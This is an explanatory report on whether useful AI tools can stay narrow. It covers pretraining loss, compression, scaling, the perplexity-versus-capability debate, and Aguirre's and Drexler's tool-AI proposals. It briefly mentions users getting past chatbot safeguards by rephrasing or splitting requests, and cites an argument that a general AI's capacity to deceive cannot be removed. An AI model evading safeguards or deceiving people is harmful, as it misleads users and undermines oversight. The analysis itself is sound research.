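# Can useful AI tools be narrow, or does capability in language models require general intelligence?

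## The question and the distinctions it needs

AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of building blocks. It cannot write a sentence. Coding assistants are much less specialized. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the best models at mathematics and coding also have broad knowledge of Roman history, home cooking and medical diagnosis, which most programmers don't need from them.

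Researchers disagree about whether a strong coding assistant must also know about unrelated subjects, such as Roman history. Some think language models are useful because of a single broad ability that they acquire by learning to predict text, so strong tools require that ability. Others think most of the benefit could come from narrow tools that neither write open-ended text nor reason across fields, an idea often called "tool AI".

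In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of the most capable models so that safety work can keep up. Limiting general ability would also limit useful tools if their skills come only with general ability, but much of the benefit could remain if those skills can be developed without it.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large set of simple computing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. It reads and produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers build it in stages, starting with pretraining, the broadest stage.

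*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how developers train a language model. The network's weights start at random values. The developers feed in a passage of text, and at each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. A formula scores the probability it gave to the actual next token. An algorithm then works backwards through the network, adjusting each weight slightly to make the real text a little more likely. The developers repeat this over an enormous body of text, hoping that the regularities the network learns will help it with text it has not seen.

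The score for one token is its surprisal, minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the network gave it. A correct token with a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and a correct token with a probability of one eighth costs 3 bits. Over a text of $T$ tokens the average is

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. On text that the model has not seen, this average is the pretraining loss. Lower is better. Its exponential is the perplexity: an average of 3 bits gives $2^3 = 8$, so the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens at every step.

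This formula gives every token equal weight, whatever its subject. The training text includes Python programs, histories of the Roman republic and recipes, so a model that later becomes a coding assistant learns from all of them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes pretraining runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and is not yet much of an assistant. Given a question, it may produce an answer or five more questions, since either can follow a question on the web.

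Two kinds of later training change that. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses, or a large collection of radiological images for a radiology model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and the training procedure rewards those that score well. The score may come from people's preferences, or from an automatic check that a mathematical answer is right or that a program runs correctly. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants, among other things. The pretraining loss reflects none of this later training because it is measured beforehand.

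How much each stage contributes is disputed. Pachocki (2026) holds in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the later methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training one predictor on a very large corpus. The argument from prediction starts from this claim. A letter from the education company deeplearning.ai, *large language models are general but not that general*, instead emphasises targeted work. A laboratory that wants its model to do well in a particular programming language, or in a niche in healthcare or finance, may have to find or generate a lot of data for that area and clean it. To teach a model to use a web browser, developers may build many simulated environments in which it repeatedly practises a narrow set of tasks.

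### What "general" and "narrow" mean

A general model is competent in many unrelated fields. A narrow tool does one kind of task well and cannot do most others. Narrow tools can still be powerful. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025) cites AlphaFold and Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, as systems that are each far beyond human level at one highly specific task.

Published definitions agree on the clear cases but disagree on borderline ones, mostly over how to count what a system could be adapted to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) classifies a system as general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of tasks or if people can adapt it to do so, and it classifies self-driving cars as narrow. AlphaFold is harder to classify. *The myth of the monolith* (Kerry and Mishra, 2025) uses it as the standard example of narrow AI, built for a defined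 set of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because models for protein structure are also used to predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind and design certain short protein chains.

Both descriptions of the system are accurate. But all of those further jobs concern the shape and binding of molecules, and doing them well would not enable AlphaFold 3 to draft a letter. For the purposes of this report, it is therefore a narrow tool.

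Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, offer a more exact definition of generality. Given a collection of tasks, each weighted by how often it comes up, let $f_M(t)$ be the performance of model $M$ on task $t$, from 0 to 1. The generality of $M$ is its expected performance over the collection. The obvious weakness of this definition is that the result depends on which tasks are in the collection. If it were filled with protein problems, AlphaFold would count as very general. Dhar and colleagues themselves raise another difficulty: two systems can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore also want to know how success declines as tasks get harder.

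Dhar and colleagues separate generality from what they call realism, the assumption that one hidden trait, "intelligence", produces the performance on all the tasks. They imagine engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. An engineer can aim for a robot that plays all three games well without supposing that it has athletic intelligence. Likewise, we can call a language model general because of what it can do, without claiming that general intelligence explains why it can do it. A model might owe its breadth to one shared ability or to many separate ones that its developers trained side by side, and the work on niche data and practice environments makes the latter at least conceivable. Dhar and colleagues think that evaluation doesn't need to assume a hidden trait.

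### Narrow in ability and narrow in use

A company can build a customer-service chatbot on top of another company's general model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives as an ordinary case of deployment. Customers see a program that discusses parcels and refunds. The underlying model can still write malware or explain the fall of the Roman republic, but instructions and filters around it keep the chatbot to customer service. The same report notes that users can sometimes get past such safeguards and obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

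Unlike the chatbot, which is narrow in use, AlphaFold is narrow in ability. Its network has no other abilities that a user could unlock by getting around an instruction.

A product that does only one job may still have a general model inside, which is hard to see from outside. Kerry and Mishra describe customer-service chatbots that use a generative model for conversation and for sorting and retrieving information, jobs that once took separate models. Safety arguments for narrow AI mostly concern what the model can do. Michaud and colleagues suggest that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous capabilities and may be easier to understand or verify. Making a general model refuse some requests does not by itself bring these benefits.

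A specialist model is one that developers have trained or adapted mainly for one field. It may have begun as a general model, as Michaud and colleagues note most domain-specific models today did. For example, a general model with extra training on radiological images is a specialist model in radiology, but the label "specialist" doesn't indicate how much it can still do in unrelated subjects such as cooking. That has to be tested.

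### How freely a tool writes and how widely it reasons

The case for narrow tools involves restricting two separate abilities, open-ended writing and reasoning across fields. Familiar tasks can be compared by how much of each they require.

| Task | How freely the tool writes | How widely it reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure prediction | Not at all; it outputs the positions of atoms | Within one field |
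| Driving | Not at all; it outputs steering and braking | Within traffic, which includes some very odd events |
| Speech transcription | Hardly; the recording fixes the words | Little; enough context to tell "their" from "there" |
| Translation | Somewhat; the source fixes the meaning, the tool picks the wording | As widely as the source text requires |
| Code completion | From the rest of a line to a whole function, in a formal language | Mostly software, plus whatever the program is about |
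| Research assistance | Freely; summaries, arguments, plans | Across fields |

These placements are rough, and those of translation and code completion could shift a lot depending on the task. Translating weather bulletins takes a small vocabulary and almost no knowledge of the world, while translating patent disputes requires understanding both the law and the machinery. Code completion varies even more. Finishing a line when the variable names make the answer obvious is close to transcription, but writing a program that calculates a country's income tax requires knowing its tax code.

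The ordinary chatbot is at the free end of the writing scale. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes how ChatGPT, when it first appeared, could write essays, poems, rap lyrics, imitations of famous authors, students' homework and convincing peer reviews of scientific papers.

The two scales can vary separately, although across the six tasks the tools that write more also tend to reason more widely. A system that answers any question about world affairs with only a probability may need economics, military history and the biographies of politicians to get that number right. Amazon's HealthScribe, which Kerry and Mishra list among specialised models, generates clinical notes. Such notes are continuous prose, but the consultation determines nearly all of their content. A rule that restricted only the length or freedom of a tool's output could therefore permit very broad reasoning and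 restrict some fairly modest software.

### Four claims inside one

People who say that capability is inseparable from general intelligence may mean any of four things.

1. Abilities rise and fall together in existing models. A model that beats another at mathematics will usually beat it at law and translation as well.
2. A strong narrow skill needs broad training. A network that has seen only code will not match one that has also read everything else.
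3. Developers cannot remove the breadth afterwards without harming the skill.
4. The work that people want done needs breadth, so narrow tools would leave most of it undone even if each were excellent.

The claim that abilities move together means that they are correlated across existing models. A hidden general ability would explain this correlation. It would also be explained if laboratories train their models on much the same text and improve everything at once, in which case a laboratory that trained differently could break the pattern. Inferring "nobody can build a good narrow model" from "the best models are good at everything" therefore requires a further premise about training.

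That premise, the claim about broad training, concerns how networks learn. Michaud and colleagues ask whether skills form a hierarchy, in which a network can learn some only after learning simpler ones. If so, a network trained only on data from the target task might never begin to learn it. The strong form of the claim is that narrow training fails outright, and the weaker form is that it works but is far less efficient. The difference may not matter to a company deciding what to build, but it matters a great deal to someone asking whether strong narrow tools are possible at all.

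Whether developers can remove breadth from a trained network depends on how the network stores what it has learned. They might try pruning, which cuts out parts of the network while trying to keep a chosen skill, or distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Pruning ought to be easy if coding and cookery sit in different parts of the network, but it may damage both if they share the same parts. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, takes an extreme view of how inseparable abilities are. It argues that developers could not remove the capacity to deceive from a hypothetical machine with fully general intelligence while keeping its capacity for advanced engineering, just as they could not build one that drives red cars but not blue ones. Developers have only hidden an ability, not removed it, if it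 returns after a few minutes of retraining.

The claim about work concerns jobs, not neural networks. It is about how often a task that looks self-contained requires the person doing it to draw on another subject.

Any of the four can be true while others are false. If good coding requires broad training, but developers can cut the trained network down to its coding ability, then somebody has to train a general model, but everyone else can use the narrow tools made from it. If broad training is unnecessary but cutting down a general model is impossible, developers can still have narrow tools, but they will have to train them from scratch on data from the field in question. If narrow tools are easy to make either way but most work needs breadth, people will still want the general model even though the tools are good.

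## The case that capability comes from one general ability

People have written down a large share of what they know how to do, in proofs, repair manuals, court judgments and computer programs. A network that predicted all of that text well would have to contain, in some form, much of the knowledge and reasoning that went into writing it. Nobody would need to choose which skills to put in. The coding assistant, the translator and the tutor would be different uses of the same predictor, and a better predictor would improve all of them. A laboratory that wanted a much stronger coding assistant would then have one dependable way to get it, which is to build a better predictor of all kinds of text.

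This view rests partly on undisputed mathematics and partly on a conjecture about what networks learn as training lowers their loss.

### Loss, perplexity and compression

The pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy loss, is the average surprisal per token. Its unit is the bit with base-2 logarithms and the nat with natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits, and a loss of $L$ nats gives a perplexity of $e^{L}$. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the "log-perplexity" in OpenAI's published figures is this loss in nats.

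Suppose a model has read "The cat sat" and the text goes on "on the mat", with each word a single token.

| Token | Probability from the model | Surprisal in nats | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 1/2 | 0.693 | 1 |
| the | 1/2 | 0.693 | 1 |
| mat | 1/16 | 2.773 | 4 |
| Average | | 1.386 | 2 |

The perplexity is $e^{1.386} = 4$, or equally $2^2 = 4$. "Mat" alone accounts for two thirds of the total. A model trained on many copies of the phrase might give "mat" a probability of one half as well, and its perplexity would be 2.

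The same numbers give the size of a compressed file when the sender and receiver both have the model. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 into slices, one for each possible next token, each as wide as that token's probability. The slice for "on" is 1/2 wide. The sender divides that slice in the same way, keeps the part for "the", then divides again and keeps the part for "mat". The final slice is $1/2 \times 1/2 \times 1/16 = 1/64$ wide. About six binary digits are enough to identify a slice of that size, and the receiver can recover the three words from them by making the same divisions with the same model. With the better model, the final slice is 1/8 wide and about three digits are enough.

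This method is called arithmetic coding. The number of digits it needs is close to the sum of the surprisals in bits, so a model with a lower loss on a text can store that text in a smaller file. Conversely, a compressor that gives some texts shorter codes than others in effect assigns them higher probabilities. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, trace the equivalence to Claude Shannon's 1948 work. They add that, strictly speaking, the file should include the model, since the receiver can't decode the text without it, but its size becomes negligible when the model compresses a very large amount of text.

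Compression matters to the argument because you compress something well by finding the rule behind it. A million sums take up a lot of space as a list of digits, but almost none as an instruction to add.

### What a good predictor has to learn

In *Some intuitions about large language models*, Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, describes next-word prediction as "massively multi-task learning". In Wei's examples, a model can learn facts by completing "The capital of Denmark is", translation by completing "The word for 'pretty' in Spanish is", and arithmetic by completing "3 + 8 + 4 =". Many of the tasks are ones nobody would think to set, such as predicting whether a comma comes next.

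Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, argues that memorising sums works better for a model at first, but learning to add works better later. A network can probably store tens of thousands of memorised additions in the space that it would need for a general procedure, so it memorises first. But there are 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, 810,000 of two three-digit numbers and 81 million of two four-digit numbers, so a memorised list soon covers only a small fraction of the sums in a large and varied body of text. The network has to guess the rest. The sum of two three-digit numbers can take 1,799 different values, so guessing evenly among them gives a loss of nearly 11 bits, while a network that can add has a loss close to zero. Gwern expects that, with enough examples, the simplest way for a network to predict arithmetic well is to do the arithmetic.

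Facts are different. No rule gives the capital of Denmark, so the network has to store it. Wei suggests that larger models have lower losses partly because they have room for more facts and can learn more complicated patterns than small ones can.

The same reasoning applies to written arguments. A judgment might set out the terms of a contract, the delivery dates and the rule on lateness, and then continue "the claim therefore". The next word is "succeeds" or "fails". A model that has learned only how judges write might give each word a probability of about one half, for a loss of about 1 bit, while a model that can apply the rule to the dates has a loss of almost zero. Being able to follow bad reasoning would also help, because someone who can see which step a student got wrong can often predict the student's wrong answer.

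But one bit is a tiny part of the total loss on a judgment several thousand tokens long. Wei treats the overall loss as a weighted average over a very large number of tasks, which don't all improve together. When the loss falls from 4 to 3, grammar may already have been perfect, and nearly all of the gain may be in mathematics. As a model improves, it already predicts the easy tokens well, so further gains have to come from the tokens that are still hard to predict. People who hold the one-ability view therefore expect small later improvements in loss to matter more than their size suggests.

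This explains how one network could have many skills. It doesn't yet show that the skills are one ability, because a network might learn addition, Danish geography and contract law side by side, with little in common between them. Gwern argues that the training text contains too many slightly different tasks for a network to learn each one separately, and that it can reach a lower loss by learning to work out the current task from a few examples and then do it. That would be a general ability in a fairly strong sense, since it would apply to tasks that never appeared in training.

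### The scaling hypothesis and a test of it

Gwern was writing about GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. It was 117 times larger than GPT-2, had much the same design, and was trained only to predict internet text. Given a few examples in its input, it could do arithmetic, translate into English, unscramble anagrams and answer analogy questions from a college entrance exam. GPT-2 had learned some common language tasks, such as summarising, but GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from the examples. Gwern based the scaling hypothesis on this ability and on the steady fall in loss as models grew. The hypothesis is that intelligence comes from applying simple networks and simple learning procedures to varied data on a large enough scale, without a special design for each faculty.

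Few researchers believed this in 2020. An early reply on LessWrong, *larger language models may disappoint you*, accepted that a perfect predictor of text would have to be intelligent, but questioned how close to perfect a model must come before the same is true of it, and whether anybody could build such a model. It objected that enthusiasts relied almost entirely on GPT-3 being smarter than GPT-2. The objection was fair at the time, but results from much larger models have since answered most of it. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes the idea as the foundation of the whole AI industry, but stresses that scaling works only with very careful engineering.

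Huang and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2024. They took 31 public language models and measured how well each compressed web pages, Python code and mathematics papers. They chose the newest text they could find, so that the models were unlikely to have seen it in training. They then compared the results with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics.

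Models split text into tokens differently, which makes losses per token hard to compare, so Huang and colleagues used bits per character, the total surprisal in bits divided by the number of characters. In the earlier example, "on the mat" has a total surprisal of 6 bits over ten characters, including spaces, or 0.6 bits per character. If another model treated "on the" as a single token with a probability of 1/4, its average would be 3 bits per token instead of 2, but it would have predicted the text equally well, and its bits per character would still be 0.6.

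The correlation between bits per character and average benchmark score was about −0.93 overall, where −1 is a perfect straight line. It was −0.935 for knowledge and common sense, −0.937 for coding and −0.953 for mathematics. The models came from several organisations and differed in size, design and training data, so the pattern isn't limited to one family of models.

This is good evidence that prediction and skill go together. It is weaker evidence that skill in one field depends on predicting everything, because Huang and colleagues compared skill in each subject with compression of text from that subject. For coding, they used compression of code, and they included specialist coding models, such as StarCoder, only in that comparison. A model that predicted code very well and history very badly could still fall on their line for coding. They also say that compressing one kind of text well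 may not carry over to another.

### Pachocki's argument

Pachocki's November 2026 essay uses the scaling hypothesis to describe how the industry already works. Pachocki holds that modern AI techniques mostly harness one trained predictor, even though from a distance AI may look like older software, with a separate technique for each capability. If Pachocki is right, the pace at which predictors improve is the best guide to where AI is going. Pachocki therefore wants developers to compare their models by perplexity and to use it in shared safety standards.

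OpenAI published its own supporting figures, and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main ones. The last two columns below show the converted figures.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| First groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |

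("Typical" here means the geometric mean, which is one divided by the perplexity.)

The differences are small per token but add up over a text. On a file of 1,000 tokens, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 shrinks the compressed size from about 1,430 bits to about 1,100, which means the later model gives that exact file a probability roughly $10^{100}$ times higher. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68.

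In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) studied when the acceleration began. OpenAI's data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the released models and found a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

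The mathematics results came during the steep part, as Pachocki's argument would predict. This is suggestive, but the same models also went through a great deal of later training, and the timing alone can't separate the two effects. It is also easier to match an ability to a loss once both are known. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on this scale. A future model's loss is fairly predictable, but its abilities at that loss have so far been much harder to predict.

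### A measurement on code, read as a measure of everything

OpenAI measures these losses on its own internal code because the code isn't public, so a model can't have memorised it from the web. The practice predates Pachocki's essay. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the making of that model, quotes members of the OpenAI team who called the internal codebase their best held-out test and joked that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code). They also said that a lower loss means greater intelligence in ways they found mysterious.

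The measure of a model's general ability, including its ability to do mathematics, is thus how well it predicts one company's programs. That makes sense only if models that predict code well also predict other things well. Someone who already accepts that abilities rise together will find the choice of text harmless, but because the measure relies on that assumption, its figures can't count as independent evidence for it.

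Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has raised a related worry that recent models train with more emphasis on code than older ones did, and that part of the fall might reflect that change. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested this on 19 models whose weights anybody can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the perplexity of their base models on web text, on code and on a miscellaneous mix, all of it newer than anything in their training data. The three sets of perplexities correlated strongly, and Ivanov's main results hardly depended on which set was used.

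So code seems to be a reasonable stand-in for text in general when models are trained, as they usually are, on broad mixtures of text. But we can infer little from Ivanov's finding about a model trained only on programs, which might do very well on OpenAI's test and very badly on newspaper text.

Another, smaller technical concern, reported by Mowshowitz, is that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models divide text into tokens, which could shift the loss per token as in the example above. OpenAI also acknowledges that it has only a small amount of held-out code. Mowshowitz doubts that such problems produced the steep fall in 2026, but they make it unwise to read much into a difference in the third decimal place.

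### Models with the same loss and different ability

The main objection comes from Kaplan, who replied to Pachocki in December 2026. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can help forecast how strong a model will be. But loss describes the pretrained model, and reinforcement learning can then greatly change what that model can do.

To show how large, Kaplan compared the losses with a capability index, a single score for overall ability that Anthropic estimates from many benchmarks. The numbers below come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on Kaplan's post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Machine Heart).

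| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

Claude's losses can't meaningfully be called lower than OpenAI's. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because each laboratory measures loss on its own data and in its own units. The index scores aren't perfectly comparable either, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal settings and OpenAI's models in their public ones.

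The result is hard to dispute among OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's three Sonnet models show the same pattern, with scores rising 10.5 points while loss stays the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

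This could happen through reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used to train o1 and o3 to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Wei points out that predicting a single token can require a lot of work, such as when it is the answer to a long calculation, and that a model does much better if it can work through the steps first. The loss doesn't capture this improvement because it measures how well a model predicts each token of somebody else's text straight away. Pachocki notes in his own essay that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce perplexity.

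A similar gap shows up over time. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. The models improved enormously over those years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its public capability index began to rise almost twice as fast from April 2024, around the time that reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. In 2026 the loss began to drop steeply, but according to 机器之心, METR found no acceleration of the same size in the index. This last comparison is the weakest, because the same fall in loss may not always correspond to the same number of index points.

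In 2024, Huang and colleagues studied only base models, partly because of the common belief that a model acquires its intelligence in pretraining and that later training changes it little. The figures for o1 and o3 make that belief very hard to defend.

But they don't refute Pachocki's claim that later methods harness the predictor, because a better method can get more out of the same predictor. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives the model knowledge and later training lets the model access it. Some of Kaplan's own numbers fit this account. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had o1's long reasoning training, and the better predictor of the two scores 10 points higher. The models with the highest scores in the table also have the lowest losses in their families.

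Ivanov's data suggest that roughly half of the progress in the best open models came with better prediction and half without it. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's public index from its release date and its base model's perplexity, which together account for about 90% of the variation among the 19 models. At a fixed perplexity, the score still rises by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the rate at which the best open models improved. Ivanov is unsure whether this proportion holds for the leading closed laboratories, and the correlation doesn't show how well reinforcement learning would work on a very poor predictor.

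Low loss isn't strictly necessary for ability, either. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives every Z a probability of zero, but it could still be arbitrarily capable at everything that doesn't need a Z.

So a model's ability can change a great deal while its pretraining loss stays the same. It is tempting to go further and say that reinforcement learning supplies particular skills, one by one, and that the talk of a general ability was a mistake. Kaplan's figures can't support this, because of the way the index works. *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the research organisation of that name, describes the method, which Anthropic adapted from Epoch AI's public index. Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public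 ones. Both versions use item response theory, a technique from educational testing. In its usual form the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$s_{mb} = \sigma\big(a_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, $D_b$ is the difficulty of the benchmark, $a_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and $C_m$ is the ability of the model. The fitting procedure looks for the values that best reproduce the whole table of results.

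The formula gives each model a single $C_m$ for all subjects. It assumes that one number is enough, which researchers can check separately with factor analysis. The rise in the index from 127 for GPT-4o to 142.5 for o1 could reflect about the same improvement in every subject, which would suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened something general. It could also reflect a huge improvement in mathematics, programming and science, where a program can check the answers automatically, and hardly any improvement elsewhere. That would look more like a bundle of separately trained skills.

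All of the models in Kaplan's comparison were also first trained to predict a broad range of text. A model that programmed as well as o3 but scored low on nearly everything else would support the case for narrow tools.

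## The case that useful tools can stay narrow

Few people who make this case expect an AI programmer that knows nothing except programming. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants AI to remain a tool but would let the tool be quite general. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford, proposed many systems with limited jobs and expected some of them to know a great deal about the world. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues with three co-authors that specialised systems perform better. These views can all be called "tool AI", but they reject different parts of the claim that capability is inseparable from general intelligence, and different findings would refute them.

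### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger of AI comes from combining three properties. Autonomy is how far a system acts without anyone directing it. Generality is the range of tasks it can do or pick up. Intelligence is how well it does them. Aguirre thinks only humans currently have all three at a high level, and wants legal limits to stop developers from building machines that do.

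*Engineering the future*, a chapter on the Keep The Future Human website, gives examples of what would remain.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction-bidding bot | High | Low | Low |
| Small language model | Low | High | Low |
| AlphaGo | Low | Low | High |
| Passive "oracle" that answers questions | Low | High | High |
| Full AGI | High | High | High |

The bot bids without asking anybody, but it can only bid. A small language model will discuss any subject, though not very well, and only when somebody prompts it. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, chooses its own moves and plays better than any person, but it can only play Go. Aguirre regards systems like these as the least problematic. The oracle has two of the properties, which makes it more useful but also riskier, and it would take a lot of effort to manage. A tool isn't necessarily safe, and Aguirre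 contrasts a chainsaw, which is a dangerous tool, with a pet tiger.

So Aguirre would permit some general systems, such as a coding assistant that also knows Roman history. The essay's definition of Tool AI includes general models that perform about as well as a typical person, as long as people have guaranteed control over them, and it lists advanced coding assistants as an example. This position is weaker than "useful tools can be narrow", and somebody could hold it while accepting the whole case for one general ability. Aguirre accepts a good part of that case. He writes that predicting text well takes so many different abilities that training for it produces a surprisingly general system, and that improvements in one capability typically go along with improvements in others.

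Aguirre argues that a strong skill doesn't need broad training, at least for well-defined tasks, because developers can probably construct a score for nearly any such task and train a narrow system to beat people at it. The best example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It took about $2 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations to train, about one hundred-thousandth of the $2 \times 10^{25}$ used for GPT-4. This is strong evidence that a superhuman scientific tool can be small. It is much weaker evidence about legal advice, because an experiment can reveal a protein's true shape but nobody has an equally clear way to score a legal opinion.

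Aguirre admits that driving is an awkward case for narrow tools. Fairly small systems can drive with moderate reliability, but making them reliable enough for public roads takes extensive knowledge of the real world. Broad knowledge may therefore matter most for eliminating the last few errors, even if a narrow system can learn most of the skill.

The chapter also describes a compromise in which a developer with a fixed computing budget could use half of it to train a general model and half to train that model further on a few tasks. The result would be superhuman at those tasks and have near-human general intelligence. It would be a specialist model rather than a narrow tool, because it could still do most other things.

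Aguirre argues that when work needs breadth, people can supply it. To improve nuclear physics, "we don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist", because we already have nuclear physicists, who would do more with better tools. Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer this way and considers this a real drawback. If physicists with tools achieved only a small fraction of what a general system could, the drawback would be much larger than Aguirre expects.

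The proposal would also fail if developers couldn't separate the three properties. Aguirre notes in a footnote that greatly increasing any one of them tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. For example, a short program could query an oracle for the next step, carry it out, return the result and repeat. Aguirre suggests training models with weak planning ability, or oracles that avoid questions about actions. A program like that couldn't make AlphaFold run a company, though, so narrowness seems to be a stronger protection than lack of autonomy.

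The Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* discusses Aguirre's more recent essays, which call for "purpose-built" tools. A tool with a single purpose can still contain a general model, even though "purpose-built" sounds closer to "narrow".

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) began with the tasks people want AI to do, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or designing a spacecraft. Each of these is a service, and no single service needs every ability. Drexler therefore proposed replacing the idea of one agent that can do everything with "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems with bounded jobs. Some of these systems would build others.

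Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers part of the space, like a tile on a floor. Software turns each request into a vector, a long list of numbers, and looks for services with similar vectors. If one of them covers the request, it does the job. If none does, another service trains a new system to fill the gap, which makes the first use slow and expensive. If that fails, an even slower system does AI research to find a suitable design or training method.

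Only the parts would be limited, and the collection as a whole would be general. Drexler says that the "C" for "comprehensive" is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI, and that no clear boundary separates safe services from dangerous agents.

Some of those parts would still need broad knowledge. To translate any text as well as a skilled person, a system would have to understand sports, chemistry, cultural references and human motives. But its task would remain bounded: turning text in one language into text in another. So Drexler grants that some strong skills need broad training but denies that broad training has to produce a system with broad abilities. If developers optimise a translator for both quality and cost, that process favours using computation only for translation.

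This is plausible for a network that has only ever produced translations. But a network that has learned enough chemistry to translate a chemistry textbook might need very little retraining to answer chemistry questions. Only an experiment could show whether it has this hidden breadth.

Drexler takes some of his evidence for specialisation from companies, where different people can learn organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations at the same time because the subjects hardly depend on one another. He also cites a Google translation system in which one component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few of thousands of small networks. During training, these networks came to specialise in different aspects of grammar and meaning without anyone assigning the specialties.

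Another Google result in the same report is less helpful to the argument. Engineers trained one network on 12 language pairs, using no more adjustable weights (278 million) than they had used for a single pair. Its translations came reasonably close in quality to those of the best single-pair models, and later, larger multilingual systems overtook the single-pair models. Drexler used translation as his model of a bounded service, but breadth reduced translation quality only slightly at first and then became an advantage.

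In a 2019 report, Drexler wrote that "Generality is a challenge, not a default", and found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise over all human knowledge. The report also argued that packing every ability into one agent would add needless complexity. OpenAI published its GPT-2 paper a month later. Four years after the report, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler acknowledged having expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas language models had shown that a single general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler thought that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened the argument about complexity.

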